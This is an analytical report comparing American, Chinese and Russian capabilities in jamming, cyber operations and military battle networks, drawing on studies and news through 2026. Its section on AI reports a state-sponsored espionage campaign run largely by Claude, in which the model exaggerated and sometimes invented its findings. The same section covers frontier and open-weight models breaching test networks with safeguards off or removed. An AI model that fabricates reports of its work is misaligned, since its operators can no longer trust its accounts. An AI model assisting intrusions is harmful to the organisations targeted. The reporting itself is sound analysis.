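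Several American commentators concluded that Russian and Chinese air defences do not work. *Epic Fury Reveals Vulnerabilities in the Axis Behind Iran* (Gabber and Brody, 2026) says that the Russian S-300 and the Chinese HQ-9B struggled against American fighters and jamming aircraft. Gabber and Brody work for JINSA, a group that promotes American-Israeli military cooperation, and concede that earlier attacks had probably weakened Iran's air defence network.

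The concession matters because Iran had little of a Russian system left to jam. Most of its S-300 sites stood empty after Israeli strikes in October 2024, according to *Air and Missile Defenses in the June 2025 Israel-Iran War* (2025), from the American research institute FPRI. Israel struck the air defences again in June 2025. According to Army Technology, any S-300 batteries left in 2026 had probably been using Iranian-made radars, which are worse than the Russian originals.

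The claim about the HQ-9B is weaker still, because Iran may never have had it. Analysts interviewed for Domino Theory's *HQ-Nein* knew of no photographs or satellite images of the missile in Iranian service, and no American or Israeli statement that anyone had faced it in combat. One of them, Joshua Arostegui of the U.S. Army War College, pointed out that an air defence system hidden in a cave serves little purpose. Even so, Straight Arrow News' *In Pakistan, then Iran, Chinese air defense looks like a paper tiger* says that the HQ-9B failed in Iran, Pakistan and Venezuela. Press reports that a Chinese YLC-8B radar failed near Tehran also have little sourcing.

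Iran eventually shot down an American F-15E fighter on 3 April, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Downed over Iran, A-10 Crashes in Region*. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel at CSIS, thought a shoulder-fired missile had probably hit it, according to Manila Bulletin's *US military jets hit in Iran war are the first shot down* (2026). Most such missiles home in on heat, so jamming radars would not have helped. Cancian still called the air war a "tremendous success". He noted that the American loss rate over Germany in the Second World War was 3 per cent at one point, which would have meant losing about 350 aircraft in the war against Iran.

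The campaign shows that American forces can cross an ocean, suppress a damaged air defence network and keep flying over it for weeks with few losses. No Chinese or Russian air force has demonstrated this. The campaign does not show how the same aircraft would fare against an intact network protected by other jammers and fighters. Tom Withington, of RUSI, told Army Technology that older S-300s were "as good as dead metal" against American airpower, but that it would be unwise to assume the same of the newer S-400, which changes frequency more effectively and resists jamming better. He added that the war in Ukraine had begun to reveal the S-400's secrets too.

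### Parity for Russia and for China

Russia has roughly matched the United States in one important kind of electronic warfare, jamming satellite navigation and radio links from the ground near its own territory. For some months in 2023 it was ahead, because its jamming stopped the American shells Ukraine was using from working. Russia has since lost that advantage as Ukraine has found ways around much of the jamming.

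Russia looks well behind the United States in electronic attack from the air. It prioritised attacking Ukraine's air defences when it invaded in 2022, but by the ninth day Ukraine had partly rebuilt its network and Russia had lost control of the sky. CSIS's *Air Superiority in the Twenty-First Century* compares this with Israel's twelve-day campaign in June 2025, in which Israeli aircraft flew freely over Iran throughout. The comparison is not quite fair, since Israel is not the United States and had spent the previous year destroying Iranian air defences. But Russia also had four more years of war to fix this failure, and its continued reliance on drones and on glide bombs, which aircraft can release from a distance, suggests that it has not.

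The case for China has to rest on equipment, industry and geography, because nobody has seen the J-16D jam a capable opponent. Exported radars failed in Venezuela, but maintenance there was terrible, so those failures are weak evidence about the PLA's own radars. Richard Fisher of the International Assessment and Strategy Center made the same point about Chinese air defences near Taiwan in The Washington Times (2026). But Russia, whose electronics industry is much weaker than China's, made American weapons much less accurate, and the PLA has had years to study how. American forces near Taiwan would also be far from home and heavily dependent on radio.

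It is therefore more likely than not that China has nearly matched the United States within reach of the Chinese coast, though this is much less certain than the conclusion about Russian jamming on land. There is no good evidence that China could match the United States on the other side of the Pacific. The PLA would also be vulnerable to American jamming if the Chinese specialists were right to doubt that its data links could survive an attack.

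## Whether China and Russia have matched the United States in cyber operations

Outsiders could count the shells that missed because of Russian jamming in Ukraine, but cyber operations leave much less evidence to count. Attackers hide them, victims often keep quiet, and a military that gets into an opponent's network may do nothing there for years. Perhaps for this reason, Robert Work said that China and Russia had become good at cyber operations but never claimed that they had matched the United States.

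### Why cyber parity is hard to measure

A cyber capability is harder to test, count and reuse than a jammer because it depends on other people's mistakes. It usually combines an unpatched flaw in the target's software, a program that exploits the flaw, and access to the specific network being targeted.

A state can lose a cyber capability suddenly. Stuxnet, a program that the United States and Israel reportedly wrote together, wrecked about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. After security researchers found it, software makers fixed the flaws it used, and any state could study it. Capabilities can also leak before their owner has finished using them. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spy agency. Russia and North Korea each built one of these tools into attacks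 that spread around the world.

Access is even less dependable. Suppose a military has a hidden foothold in each of 20 enemy networks, and defenders have a 5 per cent chance of finding any one foothold in a given month. After two years it can expect to have about six left (20 × 0.95²⁴). It cannot easily find out which six, because checking risks discovery. In practice, defenders who find one foothold also learn what to look for elsewhere. The military therefore does not know how strong its own arsenal is, and outsiders trying to compare two countries' arsenals know much less.

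Hackers mainly attack whatever the other country has left unprotected, rather than its hackers, so a country with better hackers could still suffer more damage if its own power companies and ports were easier to break into.

A comparison has to separate three kinds of cyber operation: espionage, which copies information; pre-positioning, which keeps access for later use; and disruption, which stops or damages something. In practice they overlap. *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), the Department of War's annual report to Congress, points out that access used for espionage can later be used for an attack. A defender who finds an intruder often cannot tell which the intruder intended.

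### Espionage

The largest recent case is Salt Typhoon, which came to light in the autumn of 2024. ("Typhoon" is Microsoft's label for Chinese groups.) Intruders broke into nine American telephone companies, by the White House's count at the end of that year. They collected records of who had called whom, listened to some calls by people in government and politics, and copied information about court-ordered wiretaps. In August 2025 the FBI said the campaign had affected at least 200 American organisations and 80 countries. The Department of War attributes it to a Chinese cybersecurity firm, one of many private companies the Chinese state can draw on.

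Russia's best-known success was the SolarWinds campaign, which its victims discovered in December 2020. Russian intelligence tampered with one company's software and used it to get into nine American federal agencies and about a hundred companies. Skilled people ran the campaign, and it went unnoticed for most of a year.

American espionage is harder to describe because its victims are mostly governments that disclose little or are not widely believed. The best figures are old and come from documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave to journalists. The Washington Post reported in August 2013 that American agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. The NSA had software hidden in 68,975 foreign machines that year but could make full use of only 8,448 because it had too few staff. China has since accused the NSA of breaking into targets including the institute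 that keeps China's official time, but it has not published enough evidence for outsiders to check these claims.

On this record, the United States, China and Russia are all very good at cyber espionage. China appears to do the most of it. The Department of War cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found 150 per cent more China-linked intrusions in 2024 than in 2023, although closer monitoring could explain some of the increase. Nobody outside the intelligence services can say which country obtains the most valuable secrets.

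### Pre-positioning

Volt Typhoon, another Chinese group, worried American officials more than Salt Typhoon did, because it had entered networks with few secrets worth stealing. Microsoft described it publicly in May 2023. In February 2024 American agencies reported that it had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, including some on Guam, a Pacific island whose bases are closer to Taiwan than any others on American soil. It had kept its access to some of these networks for at least five years. The agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis or war.

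The Chinese government denied this and called Volt Typhoon an American invention. But The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials, at a private meeting in Geneva the previous December, had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The remarks were reportedly indirect, but the Americans present took them as an admission and a warning. Their interpretation fits the choice of targets well.

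It also fits system destruction warfare. The Department of War expects China's first wartime targets to include American command networks, logistics centres and civilian services with political or economic importance. Interrupting a port's power and water would slow the loading of ships, and frightening the American public might deter the United States from sending them.

Russia has also broken into the networks of American electricity companies, and the United States has probably done the same in Russia. In 2018 American officials said that Russian hackers had reached the companies' control rooms. In June 2019 The New York Times reported that Cyber Command, the American military's cyber force, had placed potentially crippling malware inside Russia's power grid, partly as a warning. President Donald Trump called the story untrue.

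That leaves Volt Typhoon as the best-documented case by a wide margin, but the public knows about it because defenders caught it, so documentation is a poor measure of strength here. There would be no public evidence of an American equivalent in China whether the United States had hidden one better or had none.

### Disruption

Russia has the longest record of using cyberattacks to disable systems. It cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours in December 2015 and to part of Kyiv a year later. In 2017 its NotPetya malware, aimed at Ukraine, spread worldwide and caused damage, including in Russia, that the White House estimated at $10 billion.

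Russia's most clearly military cyber operation came on 24 February 2022, about an hour before the invasion of Ukraine began. Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a European satellite network that the Ukrainian army used and the American company Viasat owned. The damage spread beyond the war, and a German operator lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines. The attack was well timed, and no public case comes closer to the attack on a command grid that Work feared.

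The effect on the fighting is much less clear. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, said in March 2022 that Ukraine had suffered a huge loss of communications at the start of the war. He later told the journalist Kim Zetter that the army had relied mainly on land lines and used the satellite link as a backup.

Later operations achieved less. In *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* (2022), Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, concluded that disruptive attacks may have helped the initial invasion modestly and then did negligible damage. In December 2023 hackers wrecked much of the network of Kyivstar, Ukraine's biggest mobile operator, and left some 24 million customers without service, many of them for days. Ukraine's security service said the hackers had been in the network since at least May, but it reported no serious effect on the armed forces,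 which used other means of communication. Russia had spent seven months preparing an attack it could make only once, whereas it could destroy a power station with a missile at far shorter notice.

Ukraine had help from American companies and allies, and years of practice against Russian hackers. It also had an obvious reason to play down the damage, but its armed forces visibly kept communicating. Russia's performance is good evidence that skill at breaking into networks does not automatically win battles.

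American disruption has produced some clearer results, but against weaker opponents. After Stuxnet, Cyber Command acknowledged a 2016 campaign against the Islamic State's propaganda network. In 2022 its commander said it had also carried out offensive operations in support of Ukraine, but did not describe them. In 2026 it took part in the opening of the attacks on Venezuela and Iran, but the effects of hacking in those campaigns are as hard to separate from everything else as the effects of jamming. Iran was also a poor test because it had struggled even in 2025 to defend itself against Israeli cyber attacks or respond to them, as the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) noted in its annual threat assessment.

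A country that has not matched the United States in cyber operations can still hurt a poorly defended American business. In March 2026, a group linked to Iran claimed an attack on an American medical technology company and said it had erased 200,000 systems.

China has no publicly confirmed record of disruption on the Russian scale. The Department of War judges that China can "at a minimum" cause localised, temporary disruption to American infrastructure, such as shutting a natural gas pipeline, for days to weeks. This lower bound dates back to at least 2019, when American intelligence chiefs used almost the same words about the same kind of pipeline. That was four years before the public heard of Volt Typhoon, so the estimate gives little idea of what Volt Typhoon added. Even a week's delay at a few ports could matter a great deal if the United States had only days to stop a landing on Taiwan.

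### The rankings and the latest intelligence assessment

In 2021, before Volt Typhoon became public, the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London published *Cyber Capabilities and National Power*, which sorted 15 countries into three tiers. The IISS judged them in seven categories, including strategy, intelligence, security, digital industry and offensive capability, but gave no numerical scores. It placed only the United States in the top tier and put China and Russia in the second, along with five American allies and partners. The IISS thought China was the country best placed to join the top tier but was held back by weak cyber security at home, and it expected American superiority in digital industry to last at least another ten years.

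The Harvard Belfer Center's *National Cyber Power Index 2022* ranked the United States first, China second and Russia third among 30 countries. It used public information to score each country's capability and intent on eight objectives, multiplied the two scores for each objective, and averaged the results. Under this method, a highly capable country that shows little intent can score below a less capable one that shows more. A capability of 0.9 and an intent of 0.2 give 0.18, while a capability of 0.5 and an intent of 0.8 give 0.40. The objectives also included monitoring domestic groups and controlling information, so a government could raise its rank by spying on its own citizens. The index is a reasonable measure of which countries use cyber power and for what purposes, but a bad guide to who would win a cyber contest in a war.

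The U.S. Intelligence Community's 2026 threat assessment calls China "the most active and persistent cyber threat" to American networks and describes Russia as a persistent and advanced one. It judges that both are still pre-positioning for possible cyberattacks. The assessment does not rank the three countries' cyber capabilities, since it covers threats to the United States and omits American capabilities.

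Critics found the 2026 US threat assessment too mild. *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, a paper from the British research institute BISI, criticizes it for mentioning neither Volt Typhoon nor Salt Typhoon. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that the 2025 edition had discussed both campaigns. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) also argues that the 2026 assessment understates cyber risks. The omission probably has more to do with diplomacy than with a Chinese withdrawal. Washington was trying to improve relations with Beijing at the time, and the assessment's own statements about pre-positioning are hard to reconcile with a withdrawal.

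China has probably matched the United States at getting into networks and staying there. Russia has comparable skill but seems to operate on a smaller scale. The United States may well still be better at timing a cyber operation to help an attack, although it has shown this only against Venezuela and Iran, and China's ability to do the same is untested. These judgements rest on operations that were discovered or admitted, and a single significant leak could overturn them.

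### What AI changes

In 2011 the NSA had far more footholds in computer networks than people to use them. AI can ease this shortage. It could also weaken one of China's advantages, its large number of hackers, because a state with good enough software would need fewer hackers.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, published the first detailed case in November 2025. It reported that a group had used Claude two months earlier against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them,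 so the operators had to check its work.

Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little for anyone to confirm its account. If it is accurate, it shows a real saving in labour for espionage, but not for disruption.

Models have improved a great deal since. The British government's AI Security Institute tests them on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a weakly defended company and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, eight months later, two OpenAI models broke into a much harder range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

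Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The article also cautions that OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup mistake gave the model a head start. A military would also want the safeguards off. The lack of a security team matters more, because most of the work in pre-positioning is staying hidden.

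*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, is a second assessment, based partly on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of Irregular's hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any at the top level. There is also some evidence from live networks. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that, during the summer of 2026, models from four American companies reached real systems through security evaluations, mostly by basic means.

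Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the December result with a post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It told organisations to reassess their resilience, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC had already judged that AI would make attackers faster and more efficient without changing what they want. If that is right, the old limits on disruption remain, and breaking into Kyivstar faster would still not have stopped an army.

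AI could, however, make China's long investment in pre-positioning less valuable, because a state that can break into a port's network within hours has less need to hide there for years beforehand. But a fast break-in works only if the port has not improved its defences by the time the war starts.

### What an American lead in models is worth

The strongest of these models are American, and China's most senior intelligence official has publicly warned about them. Whether they give the American military an advantage depends on how long it takes China to get similar models.

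The PLA is clearly trying to use the AI models already available to it. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published an investigation of Chinese AI models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that they found a Chinese military purchase notice of 10 July that specified a DeepSeek model for a cyber range. The notice asked for help with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". A notice from January sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen. The investigators also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI developer, several times, but they had only "moderate confidence" that this showed a channel between the unit and the company.

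The procurement notices are decent evidence of what the PLA wanted to buy. They do not show that the PLA received the systems or that the systems worked. The investigators identified no live operation that used DeepSeek, but an operation run on the PLA's own servers would be far harder to detect than the 2025 operation, when Anthropic could monitor its customers and close their accounts.

Part of China's progress comes from copying. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the American cyber defence agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026). *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the companies allegedly spread millions of requests over many accounts. Distillation cannot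 copy everything, so a company that relies on it will tend to stay behind its source, though not necessarily far behind.

Many of the resulting models have open weights, so anyone can download them, run them privately and remove their safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in mid-2026 that the best of them were four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months in 2025. They were also cheaper to use. A long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Anthropic's comparable models, $46 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

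The institute warned that its estimate might not hold after Mythos Preview's jump in capability in April, but so far it seems to have held. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model, released five months later, could build complete exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) about as well as Mythos Preview. The developer competes with Zhipu and has reasons to warn about its models, but the American standards institute NIST also called the new model the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. With a similar delay, a model that anyone can download would match the December result by about the middle of 2027. American controls on advanced chips might lengthen that delay.

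A five-month lead can still help a defender who repairs flaws quickly. Suppose an American model finds a flaw in January and a Chinese model could find it in June. A company that installs the repair in March is safe before China's hackers know about the flaw. A power plant that updates its software only once a year, the following January, is exposed for seven months. The lead protects only systems whose owners update them before China catches up, which probably excludes the weapons that Work complained nobody wanted to repair.

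The lead also presents a problem for American attackers. To keep a software flaw for use against China, the United States has to leave it unrepaired wherever Americans run the same software. That was often a reasonable gamble when China was unlikely to find the flaw for years. If Chinese models will find it in five months, the United States has to use it soon or repair it. Access that American hackers gain in the meantime may outlast the lead, but like any access to a hacked system, it will be lost over time.

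By September 2026, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but Martin wrote that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Dave Chismon of the NCSC expected this to change because attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. By late November, the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers were using cheap open models to exploit well-known weaknesses. The best American models may help against a well-defended military network, but attackers don't need them to break into the kind of small water or electricity company where investigators found Volt Typhoon.

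## Whether China and Russia have theatre-wide networks that work

Robert Work's main claim was that China and Russia had almost caught up with the United States in building battle networks. A battle network needs good sensors and good missiles, and it also has to get a sighting from the sensor to the missile before the sighting is out of date.

Militaries want software that finds ships in satellite pictures without waiting for an analyst, because the area a ship could be in grows quickly after the picture is taken. An American destroyer sailing at 30 knots (nautical miles per hour) could be anywhere within 30 nautical miles of where it was photographed an hour earlier, a circle of about 2,800 square nautical miles (π × 30²). If the picture reaches a missile crew in ten minutes, the ship can have gone only 5 nautical miles, and the circle covers about 79 square nautical miles. That is 36 times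 smaller for a delay six times shorter, because a circle's area grows with the square of its radius.

The missile also needs time to arrive. A ballistic missile takes roughly 15 minutes to fly 1,500 nautical miles, and the ship keeps moving.

| Delay before launch | Area to search at launch (square nautical miles) | Area when the missile arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 2,800 | 4,400 |
| 10 minutes | 79 | 490 |
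| 1 minute | 0.8 | 200 |

Faster processing therefore helps less and less. If the missile's own radar can search a circle with a radius of 10 nautical miles, the whole process can take at most 20 minutes, which leaves five minutes for everything before launch. An attacker can gain some time by tracking the ship's course, sending the missile corrections in flight or firing several missiles at different parts of the circle. Most of the doubt about China's network concerns moving targets, since a year-old photograph is enough to target an airbase.

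### China's network, layer by layer

The Department of War judges in its 2025 report to Congress on the Chinese military that C4ISR largely determines how far the PLA can reach. The bottom layer of the PLA's network is fibre-optic cable, which it has laid across the mainland and out to its artificial islands in the South China Sea. The cable cannot be jammed, but ships at sea and aircraft in flight cannot connect to it.

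An ordinary coastal radar cannot detect a ship beyond the horizon, but China's Skywave radars bounce their signals off the ionosphere, an electrically charged part of the upper atmosphere, as Erickson (2026) explains in *Latest Pentagon Report*. The Department of War thinks they can probably detect ships and aircraft between the first island chain, which runs from Japan to the Malay Peninsula, and the second, which runs through Guam. Such radars usually give only a rough position, so another sensor has to identify the ship and locate it precisely. Early-warning aircraft, eavesdropping aircraft, drones and naval patrols can do that, if they survive near American fighters. Some also relay messages.

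Satellites cover areas that aircraft cannot safely reach. According to the Department of War, China had more than 359 surveillance satellites in January 2024, over three times as many as in 2018, and more than 500 by the end of that year. The two figures probably use different definitions, because China launched only 67 such satellites in 2024. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* listed more than 510 in 2026, out of 1,506 Chinese payloads in orbit. TWZ's *China's growing armada of spy satellites* quotes a higher total of about 1,900 payloads, but also puts the surveillance satellites at just over 500. The speaker it quotes for that total said the surveillance satellites are meant to "cue their long-range fire weapons".

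Five hundred satellites do not watch the whole ocean all the time, because those in low orbit cross any given area in a few minutes and many carry cameras that cannot see through cloud. Suppose 100 of them can find ships in any weather and each passes over a given stretch of the Pacific twice a day. The PLA would then get 200 looks a day, or one about every seven minutes on average. If American forces blinded half of these satellites, the average gap would double to 14 minutes and the area a ship could reach between looks would quadruple.

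China is trying to close such gaps. It is investing in cameras in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same part of the Earth, and in software that lets satellites in low orbit detect and track ships automatically. In 2024 it launched the first satellites of two large communications constellations, Qianfan and Xingwang, which could eventually give ships and aircraft some of the capacity that bases get from cables.

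Commanders at the top of the command chain decide what to attack. According to Wuthnow, orders pass from the Central Military Commission and its joint operations command centre in Beijing to a similar centre in each of the PLA's theatre commands, which then directs the army, navy, air force and rocket units. In October 2024 the Eastern Theatre Command, responsible for Taiwan, ran a large exercise, Joint Sword 2024B. An aircraft carrier group operated east of the island, coast guard ships encircled it, and a record 111 aircraft crossed the centre line of the Taiwan Strait in one day. A Rocket Force drone unit supplied surveillance for the first time in an exercise aimed at Taiwan. The command centre could evidently direct several services at once, but the strikes were simulated and nobody was attacking the network.

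The Department of War concludes that Chinese missile and air strikes "would probably be effective" within 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles of the mainland, far enough to reach Guam. The network seems to limit this range more than the missiles do. Erickson notes that one version of the DF-27, a missile already in service, can fly 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres (about 2,700 to 4,300 nautical miles). The Department's estimate does not distinguish airbases from moving ships. It is also somewhat dated, since much of the information in the Department's report stops in late 2024 or early 2025.

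### Chains, webs and meshes

Chinese engineers know that a single kill chain is fragile. Welch, Broyles and colleagues (2026), of the American research organisation CNA, examined Chinese writing on alternatives to it. In a kill web, several sequences of sensors, command posts and weapons lead to the same target. A kill mesh has so many possible sequences that algorithms have to choose among them.

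If a chain has five links and each has a 70 per cent chance of surviving an attack, all five survive 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵). If each link has an independent backup that is equally likely to survive, the chain works 62 per cent of the time ((1 − 0.3²)⁵). In practice, backups are rarely independent, because one jammer or corrupted database can affect both a link and its backup.

Almost half of the articles CNA found mentioned civilian government or military funding, so the interest is not purely academic. But most were still developing the concept. Some discussed simulations or technologies under development, and none described in detail how the PLA would use a kill web. Welch and colleagues found little sign of operational use apart from a short defence ministry statement about improving kill chains in exercises, and concluded that Chinese ambitions were well ahead of what the PLA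 had demonstrated.

Chinese publications probably understate the PLA's progress, because a working kill web would be secret. They are better evidence of what Chinese engineers still find difficult, such as shortening the kill chain, identifying an enemy's most important nodes and getting different services' equipment to work together. The engineers usually measure themselves against the United States, because they assume the PLA must complete its kill chain before the Americans complete theirs.

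### One force becomes three

The Strategic Support Force ran most of the PLA's space, cyber and electronic warfare units from 2016 until China abolished it in April 2024. In March 2024, Dahm (*J.Michael Dahm Testimony*, 2024) told a congressional commission that the force, the theatre commands and other investments had "significantly increased" the PLA's ability to control information in a battle.

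Three forces, each directly under the Central Military Commission, replaced the PLA's Strategic Support Force. The Aerospace Force runs most of the military's satellites and watches for missile launches. The Cyberspace Force handles hacking, electronic warfare and psychological operations. The Information Support Force, the only really new one, runs the PLA's communications and data networks and supplies intelligence to the theatre commands. Xi Jinping attended its founding ceremony and called the force critical to joint operations.

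The change has the advantage that one organisation now has the network as its main job and reports directly to the top leadership, but it also creates more boundaries between forces. In an attack on an American carrier, the Aerospace Force might supply the satellite picture, the Information Support Force the link, the Cyberspace Force the jamming and the Rocket Force the missile, with the theatre command coordinating all four. The Department of War thought the new forces were probably still sorting out their organisation and would have some trouble fitting cyber operations into a joint campaign. That judgement covers the first year or so after the split, and the PLA has had time to improve since.

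### "Peace Disease"

The most detailed recent case against the PLA is a CSIS study, *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026). It draws on documents and on interviews with military operators from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan who had dealt directly with Chinese forces at sea, in the air or on land. *Peace Disease* reports improvement "almost across the board", along with several weaknesses that would matter to a battle network.

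One problem is dual command, because commanders and political commissars may disagree or wait for each other when a decision is urgent. Wuthnow adds that the high command tends to micromanage. If the commissar takes ten minutes to agree to a missile launch, the PLA will miss the five-minute limit in the ship example, whatever software it has.

Purges have made this worse. The Department of War found that corruption investigations had removed senior leaders in every theatre command, and that 8 of the 42 military members of the party's Central Committee had lost their positions or were under investigation within about three years of their selection. In January 2026 the government announced an investigation of Liu Zhenli, whose department ran the joint operations command centre in Beijing. *China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons* (Ma, 2026) summarises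 the CSIS finding that the purges have left weaker commanders who show less initiative and rely more on central decisions. Corruption also affects the information that networks carry. CSIS lists falsified training certificates and maintenance records, which a network transmits as quickly as accurate ones.

Joint operations are another weak point for China. Its theatre commands have existed for a decade, but Wuthnow found that in the previous ten years only 18 per cent of senior officers had served in both a theatre command and a department of the Central Military Commission. Most of them stay within one career field.

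Jones and colleagues expect the PLA to have serious difficulties with dynamic targeting, which means finding, attacking and assessing targets that were not in the original plan. This is the finding closest to the moving-ship problem. Ma reports that their interviews also suggested the Chinese air force is far better at hitting stationary targets than mobile ones. The Department of War likewise expects the PLA to be slow to check whether a strike worked and decide whether to attack again, because several organisations have to coordinate. A carrier that survives the first salvo might move a long way during that delay.

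The PLA is also weak at finding submarines, as CSIS had noted before, so its sensor network would be largely unable to detect some of the most dangerous American weapons near Taiwan.

Jones and colleagues deliberately looked for weaknesses because they thought other assessments dwelt too much on strengths. Their interviewees all came from countries wary of China and had seen the PLA in peacetime, when it may hide its best tactics. But pilots and sailors who regularly meet Chinese forces are unusually good witnesses of how those forces behave, and the Department of War, which has little reason to belittle the PLA, found several of the same problems.

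Other American observers are more impressed. *China Expanding Joint Forces Training Centers and OPFOR* (2026), from the US Army's Transformation and Training Command (T2COM), describes the PLA as "a learning adversary" that is quickly improving its command and control by training against dedicated mock enemies. Shugart's *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military* (2026) accepts that the shortcomings are real but argues that sceptics give them more weight than the capabilities China has built to get round them. Its main example is civilian ferries that can carry invasion troops, but the argument also applies to networks. A rigid command system can still carry out a plan it has rehearsed for years, and a surprise missile attack on airbases would need little improvisation.

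### An air battle with Chinese equipment

The PLA's network has never been used in war, so analysts have looked closely at Pakistan's. On the night of 6–7 May 2025, India struck targets in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir in response to a massacre of tourists. More than a hundred fighters from the two air forces then fought at long range, mostly without crossing the border. Pakistan used Chinese J-10C fighters and PL-15 missiles and shot down several Indian aircraft, apparently including at least one French-built Rafale.

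Reuters reported in August 2025 how this had worked, largely from interviews with Pakistani and Indian officials. A Swedish-built surveillance aircraft, well behind the border, tracked the Indian fighters and sent its radar picture to the J-10Cs over a Pakistani data link. The J-10Cs could therefore keep their own radars off, which gave the Indian pilots less warning. Pakistani officials said the missile that hit the Rafale was fired from about 200 km away. The Indian pilots had believed the export version of the PL-15 had a range of only about 150 km, so they thought they were safe.

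If this account is right, Pakistan completed a kill chain in which one aircraft found the target and another fired. That is good evidence that the Chinese fighter and missile work, but the network that linked the aircraft was partly Swedish and partly Pakistani. It is also unclear how much the network contributed compared with India's mistake about the missile's range.

Several other points remain in dispute:

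- Pakistan claimed five Indian aircraft at first and six later. India's most senior officer, General Anil Chauhan, admitted some losses but denied that there were six.
- India later claimed to have shot down five Pakistani fighters and a larger aircraft, which Pakistan denied.
- An Indian general said that China had given Pakistan live information about Indian deployments. Pakistan denied this too. If it is true, the battle tested some of China's surveillance as well as its exports.
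- An Indian naval officer attributed the losses to political orders not to attack Pakistani military sites or air defences on the first night.

The last point matters most for judging the network, because an air force that leaves the enemy's radars and command posts alone is not testing whether they can survive. Over the following days India did attack them, and on 10 May its missiles hit several Pakistani airbases despite Chinese-made air defences. Pakistan's network had been impressive until India attacked it, but was much less so afterwards. The PLA has far greater resources than Pakistan, but Pakistani pilots have more recent combat experience.

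### Russia: from days to minutes

Russia inherited the idea of the reconnaissance-strike complex from Marshal Ogarkov, and Work cited Russia's missile strikes in Syria as evidence that it had built one. The invasion of Ukraine was a much harder test. On the first day, Russian missiles hit many fixed sites, but Ukraine had already moved much of its air defence. Russian planners often took days to fire missiles at a newly sighted target. A ship at 30 knots can travel about 700 nautical miles in a single day, and a truck-mounted launcher would also have plenty of time to leave.

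Russia's record against the American HIMARS launcher, which can fire and drive off within minutes, gives a rough measure of how hard it is to hit mobile launchers. Ukraine began using HIMARS in June 2022, and Russia claimed many kills, but the first well-documented loss came only in March 2024. American aircraft had similar trouble in 1991, when they searched for Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks without a confirmed kill.

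Russia did much better close to the front. RUSI researchers reported in 2022 that Russian artillery could open fire within about three to five minutes when a drone was watching the target and had a link to the gunners. A request through several headquarters could take half an hour or more. The drone shortened almost every step of the kill chain by finding the target, keeping it in sight, correcting the aim and showing the result.

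By 2024 the Russians were doing something similar with longer-range weapons. A Russian drone filmed the HIMARS loss in March, and in the same month an Iskander ballistic missile destroyed Patriot air-defence launchers travelling in a convoy. In July, drones circled over a Ukrainian airbase at Myrhorod, more than 100 km behind the front, while Iskanders hit aircraft on the ground. This is a real reconnaissance-strike complex, but it is patchy because it works where a drone can stay overhead, and Ukraine has since learned to shoot down many of these drones with cheap interceptors.

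Russia is short of airborne and space-based sensors. It lost two of its few A-50 early-warning aircraft in January and February 2024, and it has far fewer surveillance satellites than China or the United States. Russians have bought images abroad to fill the gap. In January 2023 the United States imposed sanctions on a Chinese company, Spacety, for supplying radar images of Ukraine to the mercenary group Wagner.

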